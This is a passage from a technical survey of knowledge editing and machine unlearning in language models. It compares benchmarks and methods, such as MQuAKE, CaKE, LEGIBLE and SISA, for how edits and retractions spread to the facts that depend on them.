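The scoring also affects how models compare. On logical generalization for popular subjects, in-context editing scored 31.0% with GPT-3 and 57.2% with the much smaller LLaMA. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions from the whole benchmark, Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%, which they thought could explain GPT-3's lower score. A test of withdrawal might have ranked GPT-3 higher.

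LLaMA's abstentions, which make up 71% of its failures, don't count as successful withdrawals, though, because each of those questions had a definite answer. They do suggest that a new fact in the prompt can stop the model from giving an old answer even when it doesn't find the new one. Withdrawal requires something similar, but the model must also be selective. If it answered "unknown" to every question about the drug, it would be right about a but wrong about b, the claim that the drug is safe at 10 mg, which registry Q still supports. On popular subjects, LLaMA with in-context editing answered 78.0% of the relation-specificity questions correctly, so it also lost some answers that it should have kept. The error analysis doesn't show how many of those it lost by abstaining.

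### Newer results on RippleEdits

A model can pass some of the RippleEdits questions by repeating the edit. "Carminowe" is the answer to both the aliasing question and the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records, and it appears in the edit itself. Liu and colleagues found that this was true of 31.9% of the questions in their test set, so they scored those questions separately. These are their results for a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, on questions that test whether the edit spreads:

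| Method | Score when the answer is in the edit | Score when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Further training on the new fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Further training taught the model to repeat the new fact but slightly lowered its score on the other questions. PropMEND, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains an auxiliary network to adjust each weight update so that the model can also answer follow-up questions. It scored much better than the other weight-editing methods, but only as well as putting the fact in the prompt. The last column is more relevant to retractions because a retraction gives the model no new answer to repeat.

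Liu and colleagues also wrote a benchmark, Controlled RippleEdit, whose questions rely on facts the model probably knows. It might introduce a fictional person born in the United States and ask which currency that person's country of birth uses. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the questions resembled its training data, but 17.7% when the people, places and relations were all new. The method seems better at spreading the kinds of facts it was trained on than at spreading facts in general.

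Newer editing methods also have uneven results. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits of popular subjects. AlphaEdit got 100% on subject aliasing, 48.2% on compositionality I, 21.0% on logical generalization and 0% on compositionality II. MEMIT and the paper's own method also got 0% on compositionality II. Aliasing and compositionality II questions have the same answer, but in compositionality II the model must first work out whom the question is about. The edited fact's position in the chain therefore matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the two positions separately for this reason, using 240 two-hop questions with the edited fact first and 359 with it second.

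Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, tested four editing methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on logical generalization was only 16.5% to 23.7%. They then used rules to find the consequences of each edit and edited those into the model too. For example, if an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the relevant rule is that Alice's mother is her father's spouse, so ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and changes Alice's mother to Mary. This raised accuracy to between 55.6% and 65.7%.

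ChainEdit's rules work rather like justifications, since they lead from a changed fact to the facts that depend on it, but they need a new value for the changed fact. If a retraction left Alice's father unknown, the method could not look up his spouse. It would need another kind of rule that removes the claim about her mother unless something else supports it.

Dong and colleagues also found a problem with the scoring. The correct answers rely on intermediate facts from Wikidata, and the model may have learned different ones. Suppose an edit says someone graduated from a university, and a question asks which city they graduated in. A model that has the wrong city for the university will answer incorrectly even if it reasons correctly from the edit. Dong and colleagues therefore made versions of the benchmark that leave out such questions, use the model's own intermediate facts, or state the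 missing fact in the question.

An edit can have more than one valid set of consequences. If a model that has different fathers for A and B learns that they are siblings, it could change A's father to B's or B's to A's. RippleEdits is inconsistent about this. In its example, Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a sibling, but one of its rules for generating questions gives him the sibling's mother. In a truth maintenance system, the new fact, the two old ones and the rule that siblings share parents would form a nogood, and the system would need a ranking to choose which to give up. A benchmark that accepts only one resolution may penalise a model for a reasonable choice.

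### MQuAKE and its corrections

*MQuAKE* (2023) uses multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model must say who is married to the British prime minister. The MQuAKE-CF part uses false edits, and the smaller MQuAKE-T part uses real changes. Each question has three wordings, written by a language model, and the edited model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

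The original experiments in *MQuAKE* found that edited models often did well on questions that reworded an edited fact, but much worse on multi-hop questions that depended on it. GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE-CF before editing, but after ROME edited it, it gave the new correct answer to only 7.6%. The paper also introduced MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model, splits each question into steps, and checks the answer to each step against the stored edits.

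A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter measure that counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is also correct. A similar check would be useful for retractions, since a model might stop recommending the drug (claim c) for a reason unrelated to the trial.

Researchers later found many errors in MQuAKE. Methods such as MeLLo keep the edits for all the questions in one store, so an edit meant for one question can change the correct answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts made the listed answers wrong for 998 of the 3,000 questions in the most widely used subset, and released MQuAKE-2002, which leaves those questions out.

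Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark more fully in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that its creators had missed some of the effects of their edits on other questions. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, but another question, which is supposed to be unaffected, relies on his real citizenship. With edits for only 100 questions in the store, such conflicts affected 2,013 of the 3,000 questions in that subset, or 67%. In MQuAKE-T they affected 76%. The conflicts don't invalidate the original results, because those experiments scored only the questions with edits, but they matter to anyone who also wants to test whether a method leaves other facts unchanged.

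The audit also found 672 questions in the subset whose wording left out part of the chain. One should have asked about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings asked about Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer would change the listed answer, but not the correct answer to the question as worded. Elsewhere, two edits conflicted, with one naming Nintendo as the maker of the Ford Mustang and the other naming Fiat.

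Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions and, for each one, hid the conflicting edits. An edit can be hidden only if it is stored outside the model, so they made a separate dataset for methods that edit the model's weights. With 1,000 edited questions and Vicuna-7B as the model, the corrections barely changed MeLLo's accuracy (14.4% to 14.6%) but raised that of GWalk, their own method, from 36.1% to 57.4%, which roughly doubled the gap between the two methods.

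Methods that help a model reason through each step now score far higher than the original methods. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put five worked examples in the prompt along with the new fact. Vicuna-7B then answered 87.3% of the MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, compared with 20.6% when the prompt contained only the new fact. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick out the relevant edits and reason from them, which scored 90.2%.

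These scores may overstate how well the methods would work elsewhere. The worked examples and the training data closely resemble the test questions because both came from MQuAKE, which has only 37 types of relation. Zhong and colleagues raised the same concern about PokeMQA. Still, the results suggest that even fairly small models can follow the consequences of a replacement when they are given the new fact and reason step by step.

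Some research on weight editing still doesn't test the consequences of an edit in its main results. *MANIEDIT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses texts based on MQuAKE, but its main comparison measures how closely the model reproduces the edited text when given the original prompt or a reworded one.

### Realistic updates

False edits can have unclear consequences. For example, if an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, we can't tell which countries could win the European football championship. Real changes avoid this problem, but they soon appear in the training data of new models. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems with ParallelEvents, a benchmark of 41 fictional but plausible events set between 2030 and 2035.

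The events include elections, sports tournaments and natural disasters. A language model generated them from the structure of real events in Wikidata, and people then checked that the details were consistent, for example that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed. Some questions test a single fact, some require chaining together about three facts on average, and some are about an event's likely effects, such as on the economy.

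Zheng and colleagues gave 542 of these facts to three small open models. When they put the facts in the prompt, average accuracy was 63.3% for Llama 3.1, 57.7% for OLMo 3 and 53.7% for Gemma 3. The models answered 90.9% of the single-fact questions correctly, but only 32.7% of the questions about effects. The researchers' method, SYNAPSE, trains a model on generated news articles and on pairs of good and bad answers. It raised overall accuracy to 73.7%, 64.9% and 79.1%, respectively.

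Methods that retrieve facts one step at a time averaged only 17.1% and gave no answer 72.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues treat this as excessive caution, but they also report that these methods often failed to find the relevant facts. In those cases, "I don't know" was a sensible answer given the information the model had, much as it would be after a retraction.

Unlike RippleEdits, this benchmark has a companion test in which abstaining is correct. It contains 258 questions about events that the model never learned about, or about details that nobody specified, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. Learning new facts can make a model abstain less often on these questions. Llama 3.1 abstained on 81.0% of them before training, on 69.0% after training only on the new events, and on 83.3% when Zheng and colleagues mixed in general training data. OLMo 3 fell from 77.1% to 62.8%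 and reached only 65.9% with the mixed data, while Gemma 3 improved in both cases.

This still doesn't test withdrawal, because the model never had answers to those questions. After a retraction, it would have to go from an answer it had learned, possibly from many documents, back to "I don't know". ParallelEvents was designed to avoid such conflicts with existing knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on the corrected MQuAKE data, where it does have to override old answers. After training on 100 false edits, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 76% of new questions affected by the edits, but only 10% of questions that the edits should not have affected. Adding training examples of unaffected facts raised the second figure to 52% without lowering the first. A developer using this approach would therefore need to work out in advance which kinds of facts should stay the same.

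### Rules that are only usually true

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used a program to find regularities in a database of facts, to avoid writing rules by hand. They then used a language model to write questions based on those regularities. They report a gap of up to 24 points between scores on the edited facts and scores on their consequences.

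This is weak evidence about how edits spread. The researchers tested only GPT-2 models, the largest of which dates from 2019, and the edits mostly failed. With ROME, the models gave the exact expected answer to at most 7.6% of the questions about the edited facts. The 24-point gap comes from a different method, constrained finetuning, whose score for overlap with the expected words fell from 24.6 on the edited facts to 0.5 on their supposed consequences. A third method scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the consequences. An edit that hardly worked is unlikely to have spread that well, so the models could probably answer many of those questions without it.

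The rules are also a problem. In one of the paper's examples, the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship changes from British to Australian, and the model is supposed to change her husband's nationality too, because spouses usually share a citizenship. But her husband's nationality doesn't follow from hers, and there is probably separate evidence for it. A model that changed it would be making the same mistake as a doctor who rejected the drug's safety along with its effectiveness. Some of the sample questions have no clear connection to their rules. For example, one rule is about which pages share a thumbnail image, but the question generated from it is about Carl Sagan's occupation.

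### Damage to other facts

Other benchmarks test mainly for unwanted changes. RippleEdits checks facts up to two steps from the edit, but *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updates turned correct answers into wrong ones up to five steps away. Damage at longer distances was more persistent in larger models.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, studied removing knowledge instead of replacing it. They tested eight unlearning methods, which try to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material, on knowledge about dangerous biology. They then asked multiple-choice questions about topics at various distances from the target. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most on the closest topics and less on more distant ones. Each method's pattern was nearly the same across four models, which suggests that the pattern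 depends more on the method than on the model.

Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by similarity of topic, which is different from whether one claim depends on another. The claim that the drug is safe is very close in topic to the claim that it works, but the safety claim should remain in place after the retraction. A guideline on hospital budgets might be much further away and still have to change, if it was based on the assumption that doctors would prescribe the drug.

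### What each benchmark tests

A full test of withdrawal would need some questions whose right answer is "I don't know." It would also need claims with two independent sources, so that the tester could remove one source and check that the model keeps the claim. The preservation questions in RippleEdits don't test this. Tyka Nelson remains Prince's sibling because the edit has nothing to do with her, whereas claim b loses one of its two supports and should be kept because of the other.

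To test restoration, researchers would have to withdraw a source, reinstate it, and check which claims return. Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, but only to keep their test cases separate. Finally, researchers would have to tell the model which source had failed and have it identify the claims that came from that source.

The table compares six benchmarks on these points, including one by Peng and colleagues in which a footballer's transfer leaves the captain of his old team unknown.

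| Benchmark | What changes | Is "I don't know" ever correct? | Claims with a second source? | Restoration? | Names a failed source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: RippleEdits | replaces or adds a fact | no | no | no | no |
| *MQuAKE*, including the corrected versions | replaces facts | no | no | no | no |
| Peng and colleagues: events | describes an event that changes several facts | yes, when the event leaves the answer unknown | no | no | no |
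| Rinberg and colleagues: RippleBench | removes a topic | no, it measures loss of accuracy | no | no | no |
| Moteu Ngoli and colleagues: mined rules | replaces facts | no | no | no | no |
| Zheng and colleagues: ParallelEvents | adds events | yes, for things the model never learned | no | no | no |

None of the six benchmarks removes the support for a claim while leaving open whether the claim is true. The benchmark by Peng and colleagues comes closest, but the events it uses change the facts themselves.

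Research on agent memory has a similar gap. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the supporting conversation is deleted. According to the survey, how reliably memory systems carry such deletions through to derived facts is an open question for evaluation.

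## Why edits do not reach their consequences

Edited language models usually repeat a new fact correctly but often fail questions that depend on it. One possible reason is that the model learned the conclusion separately from its premise, so changing the premise doesn't change the conclusion. Another is that a change spreads to whichever facts share the same weights, whether or not they follow from the edited fact. The model may also retrieve the new fact too late, or in a form that the rest of the network can't use. These explanations are compatible but require different repairs.

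### Conclusions the model learned separately

If a model learned claim c (doctors should prescribe the drug) directly from a guideline, it doesn't need to infer c from claim a (the drug lowers blood pressure), so editing a may leave c unchanged.

*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such directly learned conclusions factual shortcuts. In the paper's example, a model has learned from its training text that the next Olympic Games will be in Asia. If someone edits the host country from Japan to France, the model may still answer "Asia", because it never used the country to work out the continent.

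Ju and colleagues measured how common the conditions for shortcuts are by counting how often the first and last items in 3,000 chains of facts from MQuAKE appeared together in Wikipedia. More than two-thirds of the pairs did so at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together over 35,000 times, so a model could give the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without knowing who that is.

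They then edited GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three methods and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of cases, the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly but still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question. When this happened with all three wordings, the items involved tended to be ones that appeared together more often.

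A model that gives an old answer may have used a shortcut, or it may have followed the chain from the old country. A more direct test set the neurons that contributed most to the old multi-hop answers to zero. With Llama 2 and ROME, this reduced the share of cases with an old answer from 32.1% to 25.4%, but raised the share with a correct answer only from 17.7% to 19.2%. So shortcuts probably exist, but removing them rarely produces the new answer.

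After a retraction, a model mostly needs to stop giving the old answer. But someone would have to identify each stored conclusion before looking for its neurons, which Ju and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale. Shortcuts are also only part of the explanation, because 39% to 58% of cases included a wrong answer that was not the old one.

### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which facts an edit will change. For each fact, they computed the gradient of the probability that the model gives the right answer. The gradient has one number per weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability. The similarity of two facts x and y is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

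GradSim(x, y) = (gₓ · gᵧ) / (‖gₓ‖ ‖gᵧ‖)

When an edit raises the probability of x, the change in the probability of y depends on the gradients of the two, not on whether y follows from x. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 4) for x and (4, 3) for y, so their cosine is 0.96. Moving the weights by 0.01 × (3, 4) raises the probability of x by about 0.25 and that of y by about 0.24. If the gradient for y were (4, −3), the cosine would be zero and the same step would leave the probability of y almost unchanged.

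Qin and colleagues had to test whether the similarity predicts the effects of ROME and MEMIT, because these methods don't simply move the weights along this gradient. They used GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 on RippleEdits questions. For questions whose answers should change, the correlation between similarity and success reached 0.85 in the best combination of model, method and measure, which explains about 72% of the variance. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

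This is good evidence that the measure is informative, but as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that similar gradients cause edits to spread. They attribute two clusters in the results to successful and failed edits, and the gap between the clusters may account for some of the correlation.

After models were edited to make the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of an answer after one raised its probability after the other almost in proportion.

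Edits also spread to the wrong answers. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, edited models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For this question, the edit's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic". By contrast, edits in English or Chinese had little effect on questions in the other language, where the gradient similarity was close to zero.

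The paper's abstract attributes all these failures to low similarity, but the negation errors occurred where similarity was very high. The measure seems to predict whether a change will spread, not whether it should. If the gradient for a were more similar to the gradient for b (the drug is safe at 10 mg) than to the gradient for c, an edit to a could damage b and leave c in place, the reverse of what a truth maintenance system would do.

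### Two steps in a single pass

To immediately answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a language model has to identify John Lennon (the "bridge entity") in one layer and look up his wife in a later one. If the only layers that can look up his wife come before the one where the model identifies him, it can't complete the second step. Writing "The performer is John Lennon" first avoids this, because the name then passes through all the layers from the beginning.

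Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found signs of this problem in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. They looked at two-step questions for which the model knew both facts. When it answered correctly, they could detect the bridge entity at the end of the question in 67.8% of cases, and it first appeared around layer 13 on average. When the bridge entity was one that the model never used successfully in any two-step question, they could detect it in 17.7% of cases, and it first appeared around layer 21. Copying the bridge entity's internal vector to the end of the question often corrected the answer.

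This helps explain why an edit's success depends on the edited fact's position in the chain. ROME changes an early layer, which the model may already have passed when it needs the fact for the second step. WISE adds new weights to a later layer, which the model may not yet have reached when it needs the fact for the first step. Yao and colleagues observed both patterns. AlphaEdit also edits early layers, which may be why it scored 0% on the RippleEdits questions that put the edited fact last.

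But the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included worked two-step questions for 450 pairs of facts, to teach the models to combine facts, but none for the other 243 pairs.

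The models learned the individual facts in the second group. They could generally combine these facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise did no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse".

If training put facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts only into the earliest layers of Llama 3 and the second facts only into the middle ones, but accuracy remained at chance.

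The curse also depends on how the model learned the facts:

| How the model got the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, together in the prompt | above chance |
| One invented, the other from the original training | about 20% |

In the last condition, the models answered the second step correctly about 65% of the time when asked it alone, so they still lost most of what they knew. This condition most resembles knowledge editing, where the new object is usually something the model already knows about. The result for facts in the same document fits the shortcut explanation, because seeing "Russ" and "Showing" together could teach the model a direct link between them.

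Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small eight-layer networks from scratch on symbols instead of text, to control exactly what the networks learned. The networks could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as the second step in other training examples, but failed if they had seen that fact only on its own.

When a fact appeared on its own, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers learned to output it but not to look anything up. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the same layers twice, so that the second step could use facts in the lower layers. This requires a different network design, so it is not a way to edit an existing model.

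### Facts the model can state but not use

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that moving the internal vectors for a newly learned fact to other layers substantially improved answers that had been wrong. So the network had stored the fact, but not where the next step could use it.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) identified more precisely what was missing. Suppose a model is edited to make a woman a citizen of Japan, then asked who the head of state of her country is. Shi compared the edited model's internal vector for "her country" with the unedited model's vector for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. If the edit had worked fully, the two vectors should be close.

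In Qwen2.5 7B, the relative squared distance between such vectors at layer 24 was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary finetuning. The finetuned model answered "Japan" when asked about her citizenship, but its vector for "her country" had moved slightly further from Japan.

Shi then replaced only this vector with the original model's vector for Japan. Accuracy on questions of this type rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because correcting the vector was enough to correct many of the answers. It also limits how much shortcuts can explain, since any separately stored conclusions remained in the weights.

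The two-hop curse had suggested that models might be unable to reason with newly learned facts. Shi's results suggest that the second step of this reasoning usually works, but that finetuning stores the new fact in a form the model can use only to state it. These results apply to bridge entities that the model already knew, so they don't show what happens when both facts are new.

### Teaching the model to use a new fact

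CaKE stands for circuit-aware knowledge editing, where a circuit is the set of network components that carry out a task. For each edit, another language model writes practice questions. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, one question might state that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then ask which page mentions this person's country. The edited model trains on these questions and on plain statements of the fact.

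Llama 3 8B then answered 57.3% of the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE-CF correctly, compared with 27.6% after training only on the fact and 17.6% with ROME. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by about a point or less.

These gains look less impressive when the questions are separated by type. In 241 of 300 MQuAKE cases that Shi examined, the edited fact was the last step, so the correct answer was the new object that the training had taught the model to say. Shi therefore tested several methods on 213 questions in which an unedited fact followed the edited one:

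| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Similar facts kept (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
| Finetuning on the new fact | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| Questions the model wrote itself | 34% | 38% | 38% | 43% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

The last column covers facts that have the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, and gives the percentage that the model still answered correctly. CaKE lost 61% of these facts, damage that the general benchmarks had not revealed.

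For the fourth row, the model wrote multi-hop questions about the new object, answered them with the new fact in its prompt, and was then trained on the answers. This is the most direct way to train on worked-out consequences, but it added only 4 to 8 points. Dai and colleagues proposed LRSD, which pulls the vectors in a model's middle layers towards those in its later layers. They reported that it nearly doubled multi-hop accuracy on a Qwen model, but it did worse than plain finetuning in Shi's tests, possibly because the set-ups differed.

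Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

loss = L_say + 3 × (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_say trains the model to output the fact. In L_read, h is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's vector for the new country. Minimising L_read brings h closer to e, so later layers receive a vector for the phrase that resembles the one for the country. L_keep keeps the corresponding vectors for three other people close to their original values.

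With LEGIBLE, models combined the new facts more reliably than they had combined their original ones. This remained true under stricter scoring, which rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, though LEGIBLE's accuracy then fell to between 45% and 53%. On the Balesni benchmark with one invented fact, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49%.

Its main drawback is that about a third of the similar facts still changed. Like ROME, it also needs a new object, so in its current form it can't withdraw a claim. Someone could try using the vector for a word such as "unknown", but it isn't clear that later layers would treat that as a lack of evidence.

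### Editing a whole circuit

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, published in April 2026, Zhao and colleagues try to find the relevant circuit before changing the model. They give it two prompts with the same structure, such as one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and one about the head of state of Lionel Messi's. They use gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between the two answers. They then keep the few thousand strongest connections and finetune only the components involved.

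On MQuAKE, this method, MCircKE, scored 50.4% with GPT-2 Large, compared with 35.0% for CaKE. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, it scored 67.7%, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole network and 15.1% for updating the same number of randomly chosen connections. The choice of connections mattered a great deal in this model. But with GPT-J, which is about eight times as large, MCircKE scored only slightly higher than CaKE, at 59.3% compared with 56.3%.

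MCircKE has to compute gradients for every connection each time it edits a fact, and Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits. With GPT-2 Large, it was also worse than CaKE at recalling the new fact itself (64.9% against 71.7%). A larger concern for withdrawal is that MCircKE builds its prompts from the chain of facts that MQuAKE supplies for each case, so it is given the path from the premise to the conclusion. A developer handling a retraction would first have to find that path.

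*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) takes some of this information from Wikidata instead. Its method, IFMET, looks up facts that lead to the edited subject. If an edit changes John Lennon's spouse, IFMET could find that Lennon performed *Imagine* and also edit the answer to "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". In tests by Yao and colleagues, IFMET scored 23.2% on MQuAKE-CF with Llama 3 8B, somewhat better than ROME.

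### Letting the model reason in writing

Written reasoning avoids the problems with layer order and the form of the new fact because each intermediate answer goes back into the model as text. It may also reduce the use of shortcuts. Ju and colleagues found that, for items that often appeared together in Wikipedia, written reasoning increased the overlap with the neurons GPT-J used for the individual facts, though only from 2.9% to 3.5%.

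Telling older models to reason was not enough. In the RIPPLECOT experiments, worked examples helped Vicuna-7B a lot, but Zhao and colleagues found that "Think step by step" alone made no real difference to it. The instruction lowered GPT-J's score on MQuAKE-CF from 67.2% to 59.3%, while worked examples raised it to 81.7%. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, so they probably need less help.

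Fu and colleagues trained the model instead of giving it worked examples. Another language model wrote reasoning for about 3,000 edits, and the model being trained learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers on these and about 10,000 further examples. Each answer takes more computation because the system has to search for the relevant edit and the model has to write more text.

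This approach could be less effective after a retraction. Multi-hop questions usually spell out the dependency. For example, "Who is the head of state of her country of citizenship?" makes it clear that the model must look up her citizenship first. But "Should doctors prescribe this drug?" doesn't mention blood pressure or the trial, so the system might not retrieve the retraction notice, and the model might not check whether the drug works.

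### Where the dependencies come from

A truth maintenance system gets its justifications from the problem solver. Some repairs for neural networks also need such information from outside, while others rely on what the model already knows:

| Repair | Where the links between facts come from | From outside? |
|---|---|---|
| CaKE | invented links for practice; real ones from the model | partly |
| MCircKE | chains of facts in the benchmark | yes |
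| IFMET | usually Wikidata, for facts leading to the edited subject | yes |
| ChainEdit | logical rules, with the model supplying the values | partly |
| Training on self-written questions | the model | no |
| LEGIBLE | the model | no |
| Written reasoning | the question's wording and the model | partly |
| TANSAR | a stored graph and rules | yes |

TANSAR, introduced by Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues in November 2026, is the closest to a truth maintenance system. It stores facts outside the language model and links two of them when the object of one is the subject of the other. To answer a question, it searches for a chain of linked facts, rejects any chain that breaks a rule, and adds a vector for the chosen chain to the model's internal calculations. Each fact contributes a separate term to the memory, so subtracting that term removes the fact exactly.

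When an edit replaces a fact, TANSAR adds a rule against using the old one. In multi-hop tests, checking these rules reduced contradictory answers from 25.1% to 0.5%. With a simpler memory that had no rules, 24% of answers were contradictory while it still held outdated facts, and none were after those facts were deleted. Deletion is also closer to withdrawal, because a rule against a claim treats the claim as false.

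But if TANSAR finds no acceptable chain, it adds nothing and the model answers from its weights, which could bring back a retracted claim. Its links also record which facts can form a chain but not the evidence for each fact, so the system couldn't determine that the registry still supports claim b after the trial's retraction.

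## Removing a source's contribution by unlearning

Knowledge editors must be given a specific fact to change, but a retraction identifies only a source. Unlearning methods suit a retraction better, because they try to remove the influence of a set of training data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is called the retain set.

Ideally, unlearning produces the same model as training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two retrained models will differ slightly. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) therefore requires that learning from a data point and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never learning from it.

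This ideal fits withdrawal well. A model trained without trial report R has no evidence for claim a (the drug lowers blood pressure), so it never derives claim c (doctors should prescribe the drug) from a. It still learns claim b (the drug is safe at 10 mg) from registry Q. The remaining text contains no denial of a, so training on it doesn't teach the model that a is false. If an inquiry clears R, the developers can train on R again.

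But the result depends on which documents they remove. If a guideline recommended the drug because of R, and they delete only R, the retrained model will learn c from the guideline, and probably a as well. To prevent this, they would also have to remove or correct every document that relied on R alone.

Unlike a well-informed doctor, a retrained model also has no information about R, so it may accept the trial report if a user pastes it into a prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that even a perfectly unlearned model can regain knowledge from its context in this way. Leaving the retraction notice in the training data might help.

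### Retraining only part of a model

*Machine Unlearning* introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training, which makes retraining cheaper while keeping the result exact:

1. Divide the data into shards, with each document in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the model's weights before each addition.
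4. To answer a question, combine the outputs of all the models, for example by a vote.

When someone asks for a document's removal, the developers load the weights saved before its slice was added and repeat the training from there without the document. The other models weren't trained on the document, so they stay as they are.

Suppose there are a million documents in 10 shards, each with four slices of 25,000. Assume that each stage of training makes one pass through all the slices added so far, and that time is proportional to the number of documents processed. Training one shard's model then means processing 25,000 + 50,000 + 75,000 + 100,000 = 250,000 documents, and training all ten means processing 2.5 million. The cost of removing R depends on its slice:

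| Slice containing R | Stages to repeat | Documents processed | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 250,000 | 10% |
| 2 | last three | 225,000 | 9% |
| 3 | last two | 175,000 | 7% |
| 4 | last one | 100,000 | 4% |

The average is 7.5%. But if 20 other documents relied on R and were scattered at random, they would fall in about 8.8 of the 10 shards on average, and most of the saving would disappear. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists requests that affect several shards as one of SISA's main limitations. Developers can reduce the retraining by grouping data that they are likely to delete together, as *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains. For example, they could put a trial in the same shard as the papers that cite it, but they would have to do this before training.

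SISA's index of shards and slices is a coarse record of provenance. It shows that R can have influenced only one of the ten models, and only from a certain stage onwards. Unlike a provenance polynomial, it doesn't show which claims depend on R, but this information isn't needed because retraining rebuilds all the claims that the affected model learned from that stage on.

The isolation also makes it harder to draw conclusions. If one shard held the evidence that a drug works and another held the evidence that it is safe, no single model would have both premises for recommending it. A finding that appeared in only one shard might also be outvoted.

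### Keeping a source in removable neurons

Some newer designs try to make sources removable without splitting the model. FlexOlmo (2025) gives each data source its own module, but the number of weights grows with the number of sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces a design called NULLs that can handle millions of sources.

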